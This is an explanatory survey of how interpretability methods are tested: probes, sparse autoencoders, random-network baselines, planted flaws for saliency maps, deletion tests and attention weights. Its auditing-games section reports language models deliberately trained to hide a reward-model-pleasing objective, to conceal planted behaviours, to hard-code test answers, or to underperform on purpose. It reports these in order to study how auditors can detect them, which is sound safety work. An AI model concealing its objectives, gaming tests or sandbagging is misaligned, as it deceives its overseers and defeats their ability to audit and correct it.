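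Hewitt and Liang measured directly how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Table" might always be an adverb and "the" always a plural noun. Grammar is no help with this control task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the first layer of ELMo, the pre-BERT language model, the results were:

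| Probe | Part-of-speech tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly any arbitrary list of tags. When predicting which word each word depends on, the neural probe scored slightly higher on a control task with random attachment rules (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to stop a probe from memorising, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

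Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Memorising each word's usual tag can't get every word right, because many words change their part of speech with the context. Tenney and colleagues got 89% from word vectors without context. A probe that scores higher must have some information about neighbouring words, although an untrained LSTM mixes in neighbouring words too.

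Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy was 96.3% on an untrained network, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, while its selectivity was 20.6, 26.0 and 31.4. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the second layer than on the untrained network, but selectivity was highest on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from that layer, so a probe that does well there must rely more on what the network learned from context.

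### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued instead for using the most accurate probe to measure how much information about parts of speech the activations contain. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and the most accurate probe gives the closest one.

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. The activations of an untrained network that preserves every word could contain all of that information. Training cannot add information that was not in the text, but it can change how easy the information is to extract. The dispute over simple and complex probes is therefore partly about whether a probing study should measure how much information the activations contain or how easily it can be extracted.

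Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring the ease of extraction, also in 2020. They imagined that one person has to send another the correct label for every word in a dataset, using as few bits as possible, when both already have the activations. In one version of their method, the sender divides the data into blocks. The first block of n words costs log₂ K bits per word, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next, retrain on both, and so on:

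description length = n log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

The sum covers all the words after the first block, and p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label before training on it. A correct label adds 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if the probability was 0.1.

Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths, because the one that needs more examples to learn also needs more bits to encode the labels. In a control task, the probe cannot predict the label of a word it has not seen, so every new word adds many bits. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated real tasks from control tasks, and trained networks from random ones, without anyone having to choose the probe's size. It still measures only how easily a probe can read the information, so a short description length is not evidence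 that the network uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only properties that someone has supplied labels for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features without labels and have become a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability since 2023.

They rest on the superposition hypothesis. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and only a few features are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover the directions. It is a small network that takes an activation x, such as the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and rewrites it in two steps:

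h = max(0, W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder weights W_E determine how strongly each feature in the SAE's dictionary is active, which gives the list h. The decoder W_D contains one direction for each feature, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature, so most features stay at 0. Some newer versions, such as TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2,304 activations per token, a typical dictionary has 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active on any one token.

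Researchers then find the passages that activate a feature most strongly and use them to name it. In early work on small models, they found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Nobody can read through tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. The same or another model then uses each description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

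### Features in random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each model and of several random versions of it, then scored 100 features from each SAE. In one random version, every weight was a new random number with the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a further control, they fed the trained model meaningless input by replacing each word's vector with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared.

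For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with meaningless input scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did somewhat worse than the trained ones. The contrast with the control suggests that the random versions' scores come from the consistent vector a random network keeps for each word, which is enough for an SAE to find features that respond to one word and are easy to describe.

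Heap and colleagues could separate the trained and random networks with a simple additional measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the random models it did not. They stress that SAEs may still find more in trained models, and that their result concerns average scores. An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

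Some comparisons have favoured trained models more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite work in which automated scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and a study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones. They suspect that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way particular words are.

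The range of measures has also grown. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including automated interpretability, how well a single feature identifies a known concept, and whether changing a few features changes one fact in the model's answers and leaves others alone. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures, so one score is not enough to evaluate an SAE. Some of the measures cannot be used to compare trained and untrained models. For example, testing whether an edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in from France to Japan requires a model that already answers France.

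### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. If an SAE's scores show that it has learned the model's real features, an SAE that is unable to learn them should score much worse. They built three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions are random and stay that way.
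- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide when a feature is active are random and stay that way.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move during training, but only until their cosine similarity with the starting point drops to 0.8.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
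|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. At identifying a concept from a single feature, the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70, against 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by luck.

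Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. That is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, because it is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated useful direction. The strictly frozen versions fell well behind on both measures in the table. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the single-feature test is weak, and more modest evidence about the other tests.

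Their other experiment used artificial activations so that they knew the true features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

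A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the failure is not inherent in SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of the method. The results on rare features are the most worrying for safety research, since a hidden behaviour might depend on a feature that is almost never active.

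### Dead salmon and the limits of the comparison

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time tested a huge number of places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some showed a statistically significant response by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT with random weights. Activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged over the words in each sentence, had several "significant" correlations with whether the review was positive. The usual correction for multiple tests would remove these. But a probe on the same activations also did better than chance, and that kind of result is harder to dismiss, because a probe can do far better than chance and still do no better than it would on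 a random network.

The paper proposes using random networks as the standard of comparison. A researcher creates random copies of the network, runs the complete analysis on each, and checks how many do at least as well as the trained network. If none of 20 copies does, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Instead of completely random copies, a researcher can randomise a single block, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a version of the network from early in training. Each of these rules out a different alternative explanation.

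The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly, such as a weighted sum for a strongly non-linear function.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
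- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe can read a concept from the activations, for example, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches between measurement and claim. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem and the reason that passing the test is "a low bar". Large networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when a researcher switches one off, another may take over. Exhaustive searches in very small networks have found many incompatible circuits for a single behaviour. Two research groups could each find a circuit that beats every random copy and still disagree about how the network works. To decide between them, someone would have to find an input or intervention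 for which the circuits predict different outputs.

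## Tests in which the right answer is known

A method that does better on a trained network than on a random one may still explain the trained network wrongly. To test its explanations, researchers need a network when they already know what it relies on. They usually make one by planting a flaw or a rule during training and confirming that the network relies on it. Then they check whether the method finds it. In medicine, they can also ask experts to mark the part of an image that matters and compare the marks with a saliency map.

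Most of these tests concern debugging, where the case for using explainable AI is strongest. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who think the field should give up trying to explain black boxes, agree that its tools help with debugging.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get right answers from an unintended cue.

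Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well. The researchers used LRP to draw saliency maps for each classifier. The network's maps marked the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture.

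The researchers checked this by changing the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can read thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect. This exposed a flaw in the neural network too. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. In aeroplane images the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

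Altering the images confirmed both flaws, so the evidence for them is good. But these successes don't show how often the method finds flaws, because nobody knows what other flaws the two classifiers had. People looking at the maps had overlooked the padding. To count the misses, researchers have to plant the flaws themselves.

### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and tried 15 attribution methods on them:

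| Bug | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Most methods marked the background |
| Wrong labels | They flipped 10% of the training labels | A mislabelled image had nearly the same map as it had with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | They replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
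| Wrong kind of input | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits or on animals | The maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing, though the ranking of the pixels was usually unrelated |

The maps did well only on the first bug, and their scores depended on the answer key. Against a strict key, which gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal, most methods had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The higher scores, 0.78 to 0.98, came from a looser key that the researchers had adjusted using each method's own map of the background without an animal.

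They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. For each model, the testers saw images, predictions and maps made by the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3, in that order. The model with mislabelled training data got 1, 2 and 1, but the testers said they had relied on its wrong predictions, not the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its maps did not mark the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

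### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

The assumed right answer for the background bug may itself be wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together, so a map that marks the animal as well as the background might be right. They make a similar objection to Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which found that some methods wrongly mark unimportant features as important. The benchmark depends on the assumption that a network will use any object that correlates with the label, although the network could get the answer from the background alone.

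Zhou and colleagues removed the alternative. In the simplest version of their procedure:

1. They take photographs of two similar bird species and replace each label with the result of a coin toss.
2. They alter every image whose new label is "positive", for example by adding a watermark.
3. They train a network on the result and keep it only if it scores above 95% on new images.

Because the labels are now unrelated to the birds, a network that ignores the watermark will score 50% on average, so one that scores above 95% must be using it. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r and flips otherwise, the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the watermark is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

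An attribution method should then give almost all of its total to the altered region:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the altered region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Besides watermarks they used blurring, noise, and changes of brightness and colour, and they tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best. On average it gave 69% of the attribution to regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would give 40%. It worked better on more visible watermarks, but the subtle artefacts are the ones that people most need help to find.

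The methods also tended to miss cases where a network relied on the absence of a watermark. A network can learn to label an image "negative" because the corner where a watermark would appear is empty. Methods such as LIME, which hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, can easily hide a watermark but cannot easily create one. If a network cleared a patient because an X-ray had no cancer-centre timestamp, the map might therefore point to the lungs.

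The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones, and trained networks that classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention weight in the first network, and about 10% on average over eleven training runs. Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the text from those words only, selected articles almost exclusively. In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review carried information, and the rationale models also selected some uninformative articles from the other half.

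They advise developers to test an interpretability tool before using it on a real model, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the tool finds it.

### Cues that the analyst does not suspect

In all these tests, someone knew which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) instead imagined an engineer who has never thought about hospital tags and receives a network that detects arthritis from the tag on an X-ray. They planted three cues, a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as flawed if adding a cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the class linked to that cue, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

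They compared maps with SSIM and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | Good result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, against the tag itself | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of the same untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
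| Sound network's map of a tagged image, against the tag itself | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that an engineer who already suspects the network is using the tag can confirm it from a map. The last row shows a risk of false alarms, since the maps mark the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

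The middle row represents an engineer who looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues count this result as a failure, but on their own scale three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar, so the flaw did leave some trace. The engineer could make little use of it without a sound copy of the network for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes that some of them may be effective.

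Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some knew that the model being tested might rely on a spurious cue. Each group saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, only the predictions, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. Participants rated the flawed model on a scale from 1 to 5. Only the group that saw TCAV results and knew about the possible cue rejected it, with a median of 2. The other groups' medians were 3 or 4.

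This removes much of the case for saliency maps as debugging tools. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a tag doesn't need a map, because they can test this more directly by adding the tag to some images and checking the predictions. Maps would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence for them is weakest there. The best counterevidence is Lapuschkin and colleagues' discoveries, though these involved visible marks that appeared in the images they examined.

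### Experts' marks on medical images

Researchers who build medical classifiers compare saliency maps with what a specialist would look at, and rarely plant a known signal in the images. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes that a radiologist had drawn around abnormalities. It reports good agreement overall, but two of its three networks located small nodules poorly.

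*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with lesions that radiologists had outlined on 912 CT images. The overlap, measured as the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either, averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 chest X-ray heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, though 9 showed attention to visible artefacts. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review could not show what the maps look like when it fails.

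A high score of this kind is hard to interpret because two things could be wrong, the map or the network:

| | Map marks the lesion | Map marks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the lesion | Map and expert agree, and the map is right | They disagree, and the map is wrong |
| Network relies on something else | They agree, and the map is wrong | They disagree, and the map may be right |

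An expert's outline of the relevant part of an image can show whether a saliency map matches human judgment, but not what the network relied on. As Zhou and colleagues also argue, agreement with people is therefore evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A faithful map of that network would have disagreed with radiologists' outlines. To find out what a network relies on, a researcher has to plant a cue or alter the image.

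### Auditing games

Safety researchers plant flaws in language models for the same reason, but they also study whether a model can conceal them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to admit this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting the features of sparse autoencoders, one of several techniques in the exercise. The teams did better than the blinded participants did with saliency maps, although this result comes from one planted objective and four teams.

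A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of human players. It includes 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic. Each version learned its behaviour from either chats that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, and was then trained, in one of two ways, not to confess.

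The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour:

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent chats with the target and can change its instructions | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
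| Assisted user sampling | The target writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The target has to continue replies whose first words the helper wrote | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Without the helper model, they did no better than chatting, at about 35%, so most of their gain came from producing many varied prompts.

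Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with one model, which disparaged AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with that model and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Assisted prefilling and text completion each succeeded in 15.

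Sheshadri and colleagues think the agent is part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder displayed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might do better, so the ranking applies to this agent and these versions of the tools. Questioning a model is also not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which investigators without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

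*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes another auditing method, in which the auditor retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. This can make the model show a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

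The image studies and the auditing games differ in what the searcher had to find:

| Study | What the researchers planted | Who or what searched | What the searcher knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Bugs in data, weights and inputs | Attribution methods, and 54 people | People knew only that they had to judge the model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Watermarks, blur and similar changes, or articles in text | Attribution methods, attention and rationale models | No human search; the researchers scored the output against the known region |
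| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Tag, stripes or blur | Three kinds of explanation, and 200 people | Half the design told people about possible cues |
| Marks and colleagues | One concealed objective | Four human teams | Not the objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 concealed behaviours | An AI agent | That the model had a hidden behaviour, but not which |

Finding a model's hidden objective in an auditing game is harder than finding a feature in an image with a saliency map, because an objective has no location in the image for the map to mark. The game is easier in one respect than the work of an engineer or safety team examining an ordinary model, because the players know there is something to find.

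*AttributionLab* (2023) defends artificial tests. It uses entirely synthetic data and networks, which it acknowledges may look primitive beside real ones, as a laboratory for examining methods before anyone deploys them. A method that fails on a simple case with a known answer is unlikely to be reliable on a hard one. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the way researchers plant a flaw can make it unusually easy to find.

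Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested several tools on these models, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How easily a tool found a quirk varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. Copying a quirk into a different model, by training that model on the first one's outputs, cut the oracles' average accuracy from 41.1% to 16.3%.

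The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the percentages are weak evidence about deception in a large model. The variation is harder to dismiss because it means a good score on one planted flaw may depend on how the flaw was planted.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. They had an AI agent pick out odd behaviour that nobody had planted and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 replies, taking it to return numbers from 2 to 9 when the function returned 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had misled it.

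Each such experiment shows whether a particular edit changes the behaviour, which gives a known answer to check predictions against. Karvonen and colleagues asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict these answers. It had the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in sentences. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved its predictions here. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

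They suggest that planted quirks are easier to trace than natural behaviours. Planting a quirk with narrow training tends to leave a concept active that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for the one that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation, so it stands out less. The tools did detect both the cause and the behaviour, but the tool that writes sentences explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that affected the behaviour.

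The study allowed only tools that read activations, not tools that change them, because changing the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. It also covered only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, and nobody needs an interpretability tool for those. Developers most want one for questions that no edit to the prompt can cleanly settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

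## Experiments that change the input or the network's internal states

Karvonen and colleagues traced Gemma's misreading of a function to the function's parameter names by having an agent rename them and running the model again. Researchers in all the traditions came to rely on such experiments, called interventions, in which they change one thing, leave the rest alone and measure the effect on the output. They did so because correlations had misled them too often. A probe can detect a plural in activations that no later layer uses, and a saliency map can outline a bird even when the network has learned nothing.

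Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can run a network on the same sentence again with any change. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, by contrast, never finds out how the same patient would have done on another.

### Deleting pixels

The simplest intervention on an image is to delete the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. If the map is right, deleting these pixels should reduce accuracy faster than deleting random ones.

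This deletion test has a serious flaw. A photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image is strange and not because it has lost information. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms partly for this reason. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy, which they called remove and retrain (ROAR):

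1. Train a classifier and use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network learns that the average colour carries no information, so any loss of accuracy should come from the deleted information. The test used 540 altered datasets made from three large photograph collections, with five new networks trained on each dataset.

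Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network.

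After retraining, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion, and usually worse, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad's averaging of maps from noisy copies of the image did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average, both beat random deletion by a wide margin on all three collections. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these two methods worked.

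The two successful methods may have succeeded because they deleted whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a new network can learn to fill in scattered gaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar evidence from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Accuracy held until Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation had removed 70% of the pixels. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs, did well. Smoothing the maps of another method brought its score up to Grad-CAM's level, so scores on this test depend partly on smoothness.

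Retraining also means that the network being tested is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy holds, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information. A good score is therefore more informative than a bad one. The poor scores of the three basic methods are strong evidence that they do not find the pixels with most of the information about the label, but weaker evidence that they misidentify what the original network used.

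### The debate over attention weights

Instead of saliency maps, many language papers presented attention weights as the reasons for a prediction, since the model already computes them to make it. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* on the type of text classifier in use just before BERT, an LSTM with a single attention layer on top. They changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed.

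In one example, the network gave a film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and put a large attention weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found that quite different weights, emphasizing words such as "was", also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They got similar results for many texts in all their datasets. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words give the diagnosis away and moving the attention off them changed the prediction.

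The attention weights also correlated weakly with the gradient as a measure of which words mattered. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. It was between 0.48 and 0.84 with a simpler network, in which each activation depends on only one word. This suggests that the correlation was weaker for the LSTM because an LSTM mixes information from the whole text into the activation at each word. The activation at "was" may already reflect that the review is negative, so a large weight there is little evidence that the word "was" mattered.

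In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of their classifiers attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. For these classifiers, neither removing the sentence with the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the class in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset. The researchers then removed items in order of importance until the class changed. Ordering by attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by the gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models whose activations combine information from different words, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the documents.

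Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had changed the weights. A trained network computes its weights with parts that developed alongside the rest of it. Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for every text, so no actual model would produce the alternatives. An average film review in their data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is no surprise that many weightings give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. They proposed four tests, scored with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

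| Test | What they found |
|---|---|
| Give every word the same weight and retrain | On a dataset of news articles, F1 hardly moved (0.964 to 0.960), so attention was not needed there. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 |
| Train eight copies that differ only in their random starting weights | Attention differed a good deal between copies on diabetes records without the diagnosis, so some variation is normal |
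| Give the attention weights to a simple network that reads each word in isolation | On the diabetes records, F1 was 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with equal weights |
| Train a whole network to copy the predictions but attend elsewhere | This worked: a network for film reviews kept an F1 of 0.906 with very different weights |

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last result gives considerable support to Jain and Wallace. But weights from these deliberately different networks were poor guides for the simple network in three of four datasets. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the ordinary weights. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter in general. That is a weaker property than faithfulness to one prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single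 faithful account from attention.

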